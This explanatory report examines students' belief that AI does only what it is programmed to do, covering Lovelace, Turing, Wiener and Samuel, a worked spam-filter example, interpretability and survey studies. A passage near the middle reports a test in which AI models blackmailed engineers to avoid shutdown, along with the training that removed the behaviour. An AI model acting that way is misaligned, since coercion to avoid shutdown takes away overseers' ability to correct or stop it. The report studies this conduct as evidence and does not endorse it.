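# What general-education students believe about AI agency and control

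## What is the belief, and who holds it?

Many people who have never studied computing hold the programming belief, which is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does only what someone programmed it to do. A student might say, "It's a computer. It can't do anything its programmers didn't tell it to do."

There are two alternatives to this belief. One is that AI acts by itself. On this view, nobody told the chatbot to give that answer, so the chatbot must have decided to. The other is that AI has wishes of its own, such as to please the person typing or to stay switched on. A machine could act without anyone steering it and still have no wishes, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. Attributing wishes, feelings or other human traits to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism.

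Researchers have found all of these ideas. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sorted pupils' written answers into three groups: AI as something non-technological, AI as something human-like, and AI as a machine with preinstalled knowledge or intelligence. The third resembles the programming belief, since both assume that a person put everything into the machine. Some ChatGPT users believe that AI acts by itself. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a computing background treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had acted autonomously and were unsettled. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a commentary on survey results from US adults, addresses how common the programming belief is. It concludes that few people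 know that a chatbot's replies come from statistical patterns rather than from stored answers or programmed rules.

### General-education students

A general-education student is someone taking a course meant for all students rather than for future computing specialists, such as a nursing student in a required course on technology and society. In the United States, such students far outnumber the specialists. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects colleges' degree records, counted 112,720 people who earned a bachelor's degree in computer and information sciences in 2022–23. That was more than double the number a decade earlier, but the Clearinghouse's totals imply it was only about 6% of that year's bachelor's graduates. The share is smaller in two-year colleges. Of the 1.0 million associate's degrees awarded in 2021–22, 3% were in computing and 38% were in liberal arts, general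 studies and humanities, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. These figures count degrees, so they miss students in other majors who took a programming class. Even so, most future voters and most future AI users will probably never take a specialist course.

These beliefs could affect which AI safety measures voters favor and how much users trust chatbots. A voter who holds the programming belief might conclude that AI safety is a matter of making programmers write better instructions, while one who thinks AI acts by itself might want testing before release or an off switch. A user who thinks a chatbot follows fixed rules might trust its answers the way people trust a calculator. These are guesses about how people reason, and only experiments can show whether they are right.

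Researchers have seldom studied general-education students directly. *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 US undergraduates, responds to what its authors saw as a gap in research on students' understanding of generative AI tools. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related groups, such as school pupils and adults in national surveys. *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* (Mannila, Henry and colleagues, 2026) defines "non-experts" as people who use AI without formal training or professional expertise in computer science or AI. That definition covers nearly all general-education students, but it also covers people of other ages, and findings about eleven-year-olds or retired people may not hold for university students.

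### Programming, training, language models and agents

Programming means writing explicit instructions that a computer carries out. For example, to keep junk mail out of an inbox, a programmer could write the rule "if the message contains the words 'free prize' and the sender is unknown, move it to the junk folder". Anyone who reads that rule can say why a message went to the junk folder.

Training is a different way of getting a computer to do the job. The developer gathers thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. A training program feeds them to a model, which starts as little more than a large set of numbers and a method for turning a message into a guess. Whenever the guess is wrong, the program adjusts the numbers to make the next guess slightly better, and it repeats this until the guesses score well. A person wrote the procedure for adjusting the numbers,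 but nobody wrote the rule for recognising junk, and there may be no place in the model where anyone could read it.

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They write that modern AI models learn tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. Training adjusts numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two small calculating units. In *Vorstellung eines Concept Inventory zum maschinellen Lernen (CIML)*, Marx and Bergner describe learning from data as a paradigm shift from program-centred to data-driven software development, and add that school students have to form new mental models to understand it.

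A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers later refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike. To write a reply, the finished model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. A chatbot such as ChatGPT combines one or more of these models with other software, including the chat window, filters for harmful content and web access. Programmers still write much of this other software in the ordinary way, so the programming belief fits some parts of a chatbot better than others. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that people do not program the models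 themselves directly.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot asked about trains to Leeds on Friday lists some, while an agent might open the booking site, compare fares, buy a ticket and put the journey in a calendar. Both can use the same underlying model, but the agent also has tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and code that links the model to them.

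### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Hardly any US adults think of agents first when asked about AI. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and asked them to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or language models. In the full list of answers, agents accounted for less than half of one per cent, although Casper and colleagues report that companies had sharply increased their use of agents during 2025. These differences matter when a survey asks whether AI "acts by itself", because a respondent who pictures a chatbot waiting for a question is in effect answering a different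 question from one who pictures the Terminator.

Pew also asked how often people interact with AI. At least several times a day was the answer for 36%, including 7% who said almost constantly; 30% said between once a day and several times a week, and 34% said less often. In December 2022, 28% said at least several times a day. These answers are people's impressions, so they leave out any AI people did not notice, such as a junk-mail filter. Awareness rose faster, with the share who had heard or read a lot about AI going from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. However, until 2025 that question opened with a statement that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, and the 2026 version did not include it.

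*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of all adults use chatbots, and that 57% of those under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. But adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm both society and them personally. Across all ages, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

The sample is large, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, and 87% of the panel members Pew Research Center approached took part. But the response rate is 3% when everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out is counted, and the margin of error does not cover any differences between those people and the respondents. None of the published questions was about how AI works, so the survey shows what people have encountered and what they imagine, but not how many hold the programming belief.

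### Agency, autonomy and control

Three words recur in arguments about whether AI acts by itself, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals through action. For example, a person who is asked to arrange a dinner for six might call a restaurant, find it full, and try another. The goal stays the same, but the actions change to achieve it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines agency as the ability to perceive the state of things, form intentions, select actions and produce effects. This definition is demanding because it requires intentions.

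Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without step-by-step human direction. A washing machine has a fair amount, since it fills, heats, spins and drains while its owner is out, but nobody would say it pursues a goal the way the dinner organiser does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* ties an AI agent's autonomy to how often it stops for approval, with more autonomous agents making decisions and continuing without frequent checkpoints.

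Control is people's ability to determine, predict, correct or stop what a system does. Someone can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car without being able to predict every turn the learner will make. Experts stress different parts of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it, whereas Casper and colleagues mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. So a student who says "people control AI" may mean that people built it, that they know what it will do, or that they can shut it down, and some of these claims could be true while others are false.

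Researchers have not agreed on the terms either, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes. The paper uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary. A result about "perceived agency" in one study may therefore concern what another study calls autonomy, so it helps to check what the researchers asked.

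### Preconceptions, misconceptions and mental models

A preconception is an idea, right or wrong, that a learner holds before any teaching. A misconception is an idea that conflicts with what experts accept and tends to resist correction. The programming belief is a preconception if a student already holds it at the first lesson. Whether it is also a misconception depends on what the student means by "programmed".

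Bahr (2026), in *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, traces many such ideas to everyday language. People hear that AI "learns" and suppose that it learns as they do, or hear that it "decides" and suppose that it has intentions. Drawing on older research in science teaching, Bahr adds that these ideas often survive a single lesson and that the same person may hold contradictory ones in different contexts.

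A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. A crude model can still be useful. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* cites undergraduates who pictured the internet as a vast store of information, with no notion of the cables and servers behind it. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a store of ready-made answers will expect the same question to get the same reply every time, and will be puzzled when it does not. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a non-specialist needs to understand, use and judge AI.

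### How researchers find out what people believe

For *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), researchers put short open questions to first-year students in a compulsory introductory computing course at a Finnish university, before the course had covered language models. They sorted the answers into eight kinds of explanation for why such models sometimes produce strange or incorrect text, aiming to map the explanations rather than grade them. Answers to open questions show which ideas come to mind first, but they are weak evidence of what students reject, since a student who never mentions programmers may simply not have thought of them.

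Answers to true-or-false and multiple-choice tests are easy to count. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a true-or-false item on whether language models need a lot of data to learn, and a multiple-choice item on how they generate text. One of the wrong options in the second item, that they follow a complex set of strict rules, is close to the programming belief. But two people can both tick "true" beside "AI does only what it is programmed to do" and mean different things by it. Also, someone who guesses will on average get half of true-or-false items right, and a quarter of items with four options. A concept inventory, which Mannila and colleagues are developing, reduces the problem of guessing. It is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options come from mistakes that real people have made, so wrong answers are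 informative too.

In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a short description, then ask everyone the same questions. One version might describe an AI that asks permission at each step, and another an AI that acts alone. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference in the answers must come from the difference in the text. Of the four designs, this one isolates a cause most cleanly. But it measures judgements about a story, and people may judge differently when they vote or when an AI has harmed someone they know.

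In *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*, Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner gave 83 German ninth-graders the same test before and after lessons, and found gains too large to attribute comfortably to chance. Unless a similar class takes both tests without the lessons, such a study cannot fully separate the effect of the lessons from that of practice on the test or of whatever else the pupils heard about AI in the meantime. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) describes hands-on activities with about 400 people at the Australian National University, many of them senior public servants. Participants said the activities gave them a new mental model of how language models work, but the paper states that there were no before-and-after tests and no control group. It is therefore weak evidence that participants' beliefs changed, though it is good evidence that they liked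 the sessions.

Studies that compare two groups, or one group at two times, often report an effect size. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If a class averages 10 out of 20 before a lesson and 12 after it, and the standard deviation is 4, then the effect size is d = 2/4 = 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person in the higher group outscores about 58% of the lower group. At 0.8 this rises to about 79%, so the groups still overlap a good deal even when the effect is "large". Before-and-after studies need one further check, because some researchers divide by the spread of individual changes instead of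 the spread of scores. If most pupils improve by a similar amount, this can make d much larger for the same two-point gain.

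## Is it true that AI does only what it is programmed to do?

AI does only what it is programmed to do in the sense that everything it produces comes from its code, its training data, the input it receives and some chance. But people who make this claim may also mean that a person wrote a rule for each thing the system does, that the system does only what its makers want, or that its makers can explain whatever it does. None of these is true of a modern chatbot. People have argued about the claim, often without separating its meanings, since 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote about a computer that did not yet exist.

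### Lovelace and Turing

The computer was the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never finished. It was to take its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace translated an article about it and added seven notes. In the last, Note G, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

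In Lovelace's account, people had to supply the procedure, but the results could be new to them. She pointed out in Note F that nobody needs to have solved a problem before giving it to the engine, as long as they know which operations it should carry out. One of her examples was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 quantities that describe it, and the calculations agreed exactly on only 101. She thought the engine would eliminate the arithmetic errors. In Note A, she suggested that the engine might even compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on.

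The British mathematician Alan Turing added the word "only" to Lovelace's sentence when he answered her in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a paper on whether machines can think. Turing (1950) responded to several forms of the objection. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. Another form of the objection was that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. He thought people who consider such surprise impossible assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

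Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. A person had written the whole program, and it used only 1,000 units of storage, but Turing defied anyone to predict its answer to an untried number by studying its other answers.

Turing's other reply is closer to modern AI. He suggested that instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind, people could write a simpler one that imitates a child's and then educate it, partly through signals for reward and punishment. A punishment would make whatever the machine had just done less likely to happen again, and a reward would make it more likely. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, though he did not count the experiment as a success. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the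 machine but could still predict its behavior to some extent. Given this, he wrote, it "appears strange" to insist that a machine can do only what people know how to command.

Turing himself raised an obvious objection, asking how learning can change a program's rules if those rules are supposed to settle how it will react to anything that happens. He answered that the basic rules stay the same and only lesser, temporary rules change, just as ordinary laws come and go under the Constitution of the United States. In a modern system, the training procedure corresponds to the constitution and the model's numbers to the ordinary laws.

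### Wiener and Samuel

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that within 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features of the game that might matter. He did not know how much each feature should count, or even whether it should count for or against a move.

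In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used checkers programs to dispute the popular opinion that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. A fixed program gives set weights to features such as pieces lost and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews earlier games and works out which weights would have fitted the won games best. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener concluded that the makers of these machines do not have completely effective control over them, although he admitted that the list of features stayed fixed and that the programs were clumsy at finishing a game.

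Wiener worried that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when it is too late to turn it off. He also worried that a machine may carry out an instruction its owner should never have given. He wrote that if the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, the factory may bankrupt the owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

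Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* page, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he says, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules.

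Samuel did not change his mind when the program kept beating him. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported for *Fortune* that Samuel attributed its victories to memory, accuracy and speed. He argued that people would stay ahead of machines because they would have to understand a task better before they could instruct a machine to do it. He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but he thought the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy was about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Samuel (1981) later called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

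Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the checkers program had done. Samuel cared about where its behavior came from, while Wiener cared about whether the people behind it could foresee or stop it. The idea of a subsidiary intention obscures this difference, because an outcome can follow from people's instructions without being something they wanted. If a program set to win at checkers comes to favor moves that keep its pieces mobile, it seems fair to say that Samuel intended this indirectly. But the unsold bottles also follow from the factory owner's instruction, and the owner did not intend to go bankrupt.

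### Four readings of the claim

"AI does only what it is programmed to do" can therefore mean at least four things:

- (a) every output follows from the code, the training data, the input and chance;
- (b) a person wrote a rule for each behavior;
- (c) the system does only what its makers want;
- (d) its makers can explain each behavior.

With older software, it is easy to treat these as one claim. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, is an example. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It written partly by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, since they had put each one there for a reason.

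Even so, no software does only what its makers want, because programs have bugs. Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault. An error of conclusion happens when the machine works as designed but still prints something false. Bugs usually lead to errors of conclusion, because the computer correctly follows instructions that are wrong.

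### A spam filter small enough to check by hand

A simple trained spam filter shows how the four claims differ. Suppose a programmer writes a filter that gives every word a score, starting at 0, and marks a message as spam if the scores of its words add up to more than 0. The programmer also writes a training procedure. When the filter misses a spam message, the procedure adds 1 to the score of every word in it, and when the filter marks a genuine message as spam, the procedure subtracts 1 from the score of every word in it.

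The programmer then trains the filter on three messages, "free" (spam), "meeting" (not spam) and "free meeting" (not spam), and repeats them until it makes no mistakes.

| Pass | Message | Correct answer | Total | Filter's answer | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | spam | 0 | not spam (wrong) | free 1, meeting 0 |
| 1 | meeting | not spam | 0 | not spam | free 1, meeting 0 |
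| 1 | free meeting | not spam | 1 | spam (wrong) | free 0, meeting −1 |
| 2 | free | spam | 0 | not spam (wrong) | free 1, meeting −1 |
| 2 | meeting | not spam | −1 | not spam | free 1, meeting −1 |
| 2 | free meeting | not spam | 0 | not spam | free 1, meeting −1 |

On the third pass the filter classifies every message correctly, so the scores stay at 1 for "free" and −1 for "meeting". Then a friend writes, "are you free tonight". The words "are", "you" and "tonight" weren't in the training messages, so they count for 0. "Free" brings the total to 1, and the filter puts the friend's invitation in the spam folder.

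No chance is involved, so anyone can work out the result by hand from the code, the three messages and the friend's invitation. But nobody wrote a rule that an invitation containing "free" is spam, or wanted the filter to hide a friend's message. The programmer wrote a way of adding scores and a way of changing them, without specifying any particular word. If the programmer swaps the answers for the first two messages, so that "meeting" is spam and "free" is not, the same code ends with the scores reversed and lets the invitation through.

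The makers of this filter can still explain what it does, since there are only two scores to look at. So training alone does not make a system impossible to explain.

The programmer can also correct the mistake by adding the invitation to the training messages and marking it "not spam". After more training, "free" still has a score of 1, while "meeting", "are", "you" and "tonight" each have a score of −1. The invitation now gets through, but the correction also affects other messages that the programmer had not thought about. For example, "free gift for you" now gets through too, because the score for "you" cancels the score for "free".

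### From the filter to a language model

A language model has billions of numbers instead of two and combines them in much more complicated ways, but people and the training procedure still divide the work in much the same way. Gyges notes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people fully understand the parts they write themselves: the code, the training method and the objective. When someone asks the finished model for a poem, each word depends on the request, the earlier words of the poem, the numbers in the model and a small random factor, which is why the same request can produce two different poems. The first reading of the claim therefore holds for a chatbot as well as for the spam filter.

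But the first reading shows very little about control, because something similar may be true of people. Burck reported that two pioneers of AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, thought a human being was no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes set the starting point and experience shapes the rest. Even if they were right, parents would not control their grown-up children, despite having supplied the genes and much of the upbringing.

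People don't write a rule for each behavior of a language model, just as they don't for the spam filter. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contrasted generative AI with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a human specifically programmed it in, he wrote, but when a generative AI system summarizes a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it produces one word rather than another. Amodei compared training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis but does not decide the position of each leaf.

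Language models add numbers using a mechanism that nobody wrote. They learn to add because the text they train on contains sums, and there are far too many possible sums to memorize. According to Gyges, the best current account is that a model represents numbers as positions on a circle or a spiral and adds them by turning by the first number and then by the second. But when asked how it got its answer, the model describes carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. So a student who asks a chatbot how it works may get a false answer.

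### How far training carries

Some of the best evidence on whether models do only what their makers want comes from a 2025 test in which Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), some of the models took badly harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers who were going to shut them down. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) gives Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate as 96%.

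The 96% blackmail rate comes from an invented situation that researchers chose for its effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the point of the exercise was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. The rate therefore doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, but it does show that a model can do something its makers do not want, since Anthropic went on to train the behavior away. According to ice-ice-bear, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on the same test.

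Anthropic also had to investigate where the blackmail came from. Either the later stages of training had accidentally rewarded it, or the model had picked it up in the first stage, from the large body of text it learned to predict, and later training had failed to suppress it. Anthropic settled on the second explanation. Both trace the behavior to training, as Samuel would have expected, but the people who trained the model could not tell at first which was right.

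Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of removing the behavior in older Claude models. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports some of the results. In one comparison, a model blackmailed in 22% of cases before the extra training. Training it on examples of good responses reduced the rate to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses reduced it to 3%.

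Another experiment trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI has no dilemma of its own in these conversations, so they look quite different from the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on them cut the model's misbehavior on the test to about zero. Clauday adds that 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Training directly on cases like the test also raised the model's score on the test but did not improve the results of separate audits. This is a larger version of the spam filter problem, where correcting one message did not give the programmer the general rule they wanted.

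So some kinds of training affect behavior in situations very unlike the training examples much more than others do. These results come from the company that makes Claude, which knows the most about how it trained Claude but also has an interest in how Claude appears.

### What developers can explain

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, has made enough progress that "nobody understands these systems" is no longer accurate, if it ever was. Amodei describes a problem that held up the field for some years. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, one of the small calculating units in a model, would stand for one idea. Some did, but most seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers then found a way to pick out combinations of neurons that did match recognizable ideas, and called these combinations features. They identified more than 30 million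 features in one version of Claude, although Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Researchers can also test these explanations by changing the model. When Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers have traced some short chains of reasoning too. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which leads the model to answer "Austin".

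If Anyone Builds It describes a case in which explaining a model's mistake led to a fix. Many models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined a small model as it made this mistake and found strong activity in parts that usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but If Anyone Builds It adds that finding the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial. It puts progress in interpretability at less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. It also says that this figure was not calculated, so the figure is best read as a strong opinion.

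The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite mistake. According to the same page, it told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later admitted that it was.

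Even a complete list of a model's features would not explain each thing the model does. Someone could know the job of every employee in a large company and still not know why the company turned down a particular loan, because that depends on what information employees passed to each other that day. Likewise, to explain a chatbot's reply, researchers have to show how a very large number of neurons worked together on that request. They have done this for a few behaviors, and it took a lot of work.

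### The best case for the belief

Someone who accepts all this can still defend much of the programming belief. Developers choose the data and the objective, and without those choices there would be no model. Training also often has the effect they want. Gyges gives the example of a chatbot trained on examples until it generally doesn't swear at users. Anthropic wanted its models to stop blackmailing people in the test, and they stopped. Turing himself expected a teacher to have some success in predicting what a learning machine would do. On this view, "programmed" loosely means "shaped by people's choices", and a student who uses it is right that a chatbot's behavior doesn't come from nowhere.

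This is a good defense, but it doesn't support the claim that AI does "only" what it is programmed to do. Training often works, but it is less reliable than an instruction that a computer carries out every time. In the blackmail experiments, two reasonable ways of training against the same fault had very different results. Samuel's argument doesn't support the defense either. He expected people to stay in charge because they would have to understand a skill before giving it to a machine. That was sensible in 1964, but developers have since trained models to hold conversations without being able to say in detail how the models do it.

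A more accurate version of the belief is that AI does what its training has shaped it to do, and that people chose the training. Teaching this version may or may not raise support for regulation, but it does change how a person would check a system. Someone who thinks that people wrote every rule would expect an expert to find a dangerous behavior by reading the code. But an expert could read every line the programmer wrote for the spam filter without finding the word "free".

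## What do students say when asked how AI works and who controls it?

Students who explain how AI works often say that it looks up its answers. Fewer say that people programmed it, and students disagree about how far it can act without people. But in published studies, researchers do not appear to have asked general-education students directly whether AI does only what people program it to do, or who is in charge of it. They have asked related questions, such as how a chatbot writes an answer or what comes to mind when a student hears "artificial intelligence".

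Readers of the replies can easily confuse three ideas: that a person wrote the rules, that the answers are stored inside, and that a person is in charge. An engineer specified the steps a pocket calculator follows to multiply, but the calculator does not store every answer. A phrasebook does store its answers. A rider is in charge of a horse, at least most of the time, although nobody wrote any rules for the horse.

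A student can believe any one of these about AI without believing the other two, and only "a person wrote the rules" is strictly the programming belief. When a chatbot says something false, a student who thinks it follows written rules would want a programmer to rewrite one, while a student who thinks it stores answers would want the company to correct an entry.

### Looking things up

The best evidence on US undergraduates comes from *GenAI-101*. In March 2024 it recruited 257 students from two courses at a large public university, an introduction to AI for computer science students and a course on learning for psychology and education students. In May it added students from across the country through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the final 568 students, 44% studied computer science and 43% studied something outside science, technology, engineering and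 mathematics (STEM).

The students answered 14 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. The researchers based the wrong options on common misunderstandings, such as the idea that ChatGPT reasons like a person or simply searches the web. They used a program to group students who gave similar answers, which produced three groups, and described each group by its most common answer to each question. They did not report how many students chose each option.

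One group, 28% of the students, mostly thought of AI as searching, but tended to combine this with the idea that it works something like a person. When asked how language models produce text, these students most often answered that models "search the data available to them" and work from stored questions and answers. Their most common answer for computer code was that models "search their database to find the best code that matches a problem." But their most common explanation for wrong multiplications was that models calculate step by step, as humans do, and make mistakes along the way.

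The 28% is the share of students placed in this group, not the share who think that AI searches a database. Some members of the group will have chosen other answers, and some students outside it may have chosen the database answer. The researchers also chose the number of groups partly by judgement, since one statistical method pointed to eight and they thought that was too many.

Among students who used ChatGPT-3.5, 44% thought it likely that their chatbot could name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl, which had taken place a few weeks or months earlier. That version had no internet access, and its training data stopped in 2023. The result is also consistent with students believing that chatbots look up answers as a search engine does, though some may just not have known when the training data ended.

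Many chatbots can now search the web, so a student who says in 2026 that ChatGPT looks things up may be correctly describing one of its tools. A survey would have to ask about the tool and the language model separately to detect the mistaken belief that the model itself works this way.

Students also describe AI as a store of information when nobody has asked them how it works. *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024) reports remarks that trainee physics teachers made about how ChatGPT works when given tasks that involved it. The most common idea was that it is a database. "It's just a database," one trainee said, and others compared it to Google. The study found no detailed description of a language model in anything the trainees said or wrote. Because the remarks were spontaneous, the researchers' wording can't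 have suggested the idea, but the remarks also don't show what trainees who didn't comment thought.

Students give similar answers when asked about errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) asked 63 students what causes hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Of the 52 who answered, some blamed badly written requests, and some said that models cannot think or do not understand what they are saying. Others assumed that a model looks up answers in an internal database. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned". This student knew that a model learns from data but thought that it goes back to the data for each answer.

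The first-year Finnish university students in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* also had to explain why language models make errors. Before their lessons, 13% of the 162 students attributed the errors to training data. The researchers counted 37 mentions of misconceptions, including that the model searches the web and that it mistranslates from English into Finnish.

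The answers "it's a database" and "it's like Google" have different implications for control. A company that filled a database with answers could in principle have checked every one first, but if a chatbot fetches its answers from the web, nobody at the company wrote them and probably nobody checked them. Few of the students in these studies said who they thought had filled the database, so it is hard to tell how much control they thought the company had.

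### Whether AI needs people

The closest thing to a question about who controls AI comes from a survey in Turkey. *Artificial Intelligence Myths* (Tunga, Geriş and Çelik, 2025) reports that in July 2024, 288 university students were given 18 statements and asked whether each was correct. Of these students, 225 were in the social sciences, humanities or education, so the sample is one of the closest matches to a general-education class. Four of the statements are about whether AI learns, thinks or depends on people.

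| Statement | Believed it | Did not know | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can understand and solve new problems the way the human brain can | 39.9% | 21.5% | 38.5% |
| AI can learn on its own | 31.6% | 29.5% | 38.9% |
| AI works like the human brain | 26.7% | 25.0% | 48.3% |
| AI doesn't need humans | 15.6% | 22.9% | 61.5% |

About six in ten students thought that AI needs humans, and fewer than one in six thought that it does not. But AI could need people without obeying them. The students who thought AI needs humans may have had in mind that people have to build it, supply its data, type the questions or supervise it, and only supervision is about control.

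The statement "AI can learn on its own" is even harder to interpret. It could mean that nobody writes the rules a model ends up with, which is true, or that nobody sets up the training, which is false. Tunga and colleagues counted the statement as a myth. When they gave ChatGPT the same survey, it marked the statement correct, saying that AI systems can improve from data without explicit programming.

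Students who strictly believe that AI only follows written rules should reject this statement, because such a system does not learn by itself. Only 38.9% rejected it, so roughly that share at most held the belief consistently. The real figure could be much lower, because students who know that engineers choose the data and start the training also have a good reason to reject the statement.

Hingle and Johri (2023), in *A Research Study on Student Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 61 first- and second-year students at a US engineering college what they thought of when they heard the phrase "Artificial Intelligence". The students answered in the first week of a course on technology and society in fall 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were technology students rather than general-education students, with majors including cybersecurity, networking and databases,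 but Hingle and Johri found that they still had trouble telling AI, algorithms and machine learning apart.

Several students used the words "programmed" or "programming", but they did not all mean the same thing. One described AI as "Robots that are programmed by humans to be better than humans in certain tasks." Another thought of robots and self-driving cars that are "programmed by a computer", and a third called AI "programming that can think for itself." Only the first student said that people did the programming, and even that student expected AI to outdo people at some tasks. Counting uses of these words would therefore overstate how many students hold the programming belief.

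Hingle and Johri report, without giving numbers, that most students who discussed whether AI works independently thought it did, without human oversight or help. Their main example is a student who pictured algorithms handling "autonomous, day-to-day tasks without human error." This is weak evidence, because such algorithms could still have someone in charge who can stop them. Another student, by contrast, described a computer or robot "controlled by a human".

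Another student had seen a video in which an AI said it would destroy all humans, and wrote that people need to stay in control of every technology they create. This opinion about what people should do suggests that the student thought people could lose control, but it does not show who the student thought was in control at the time.

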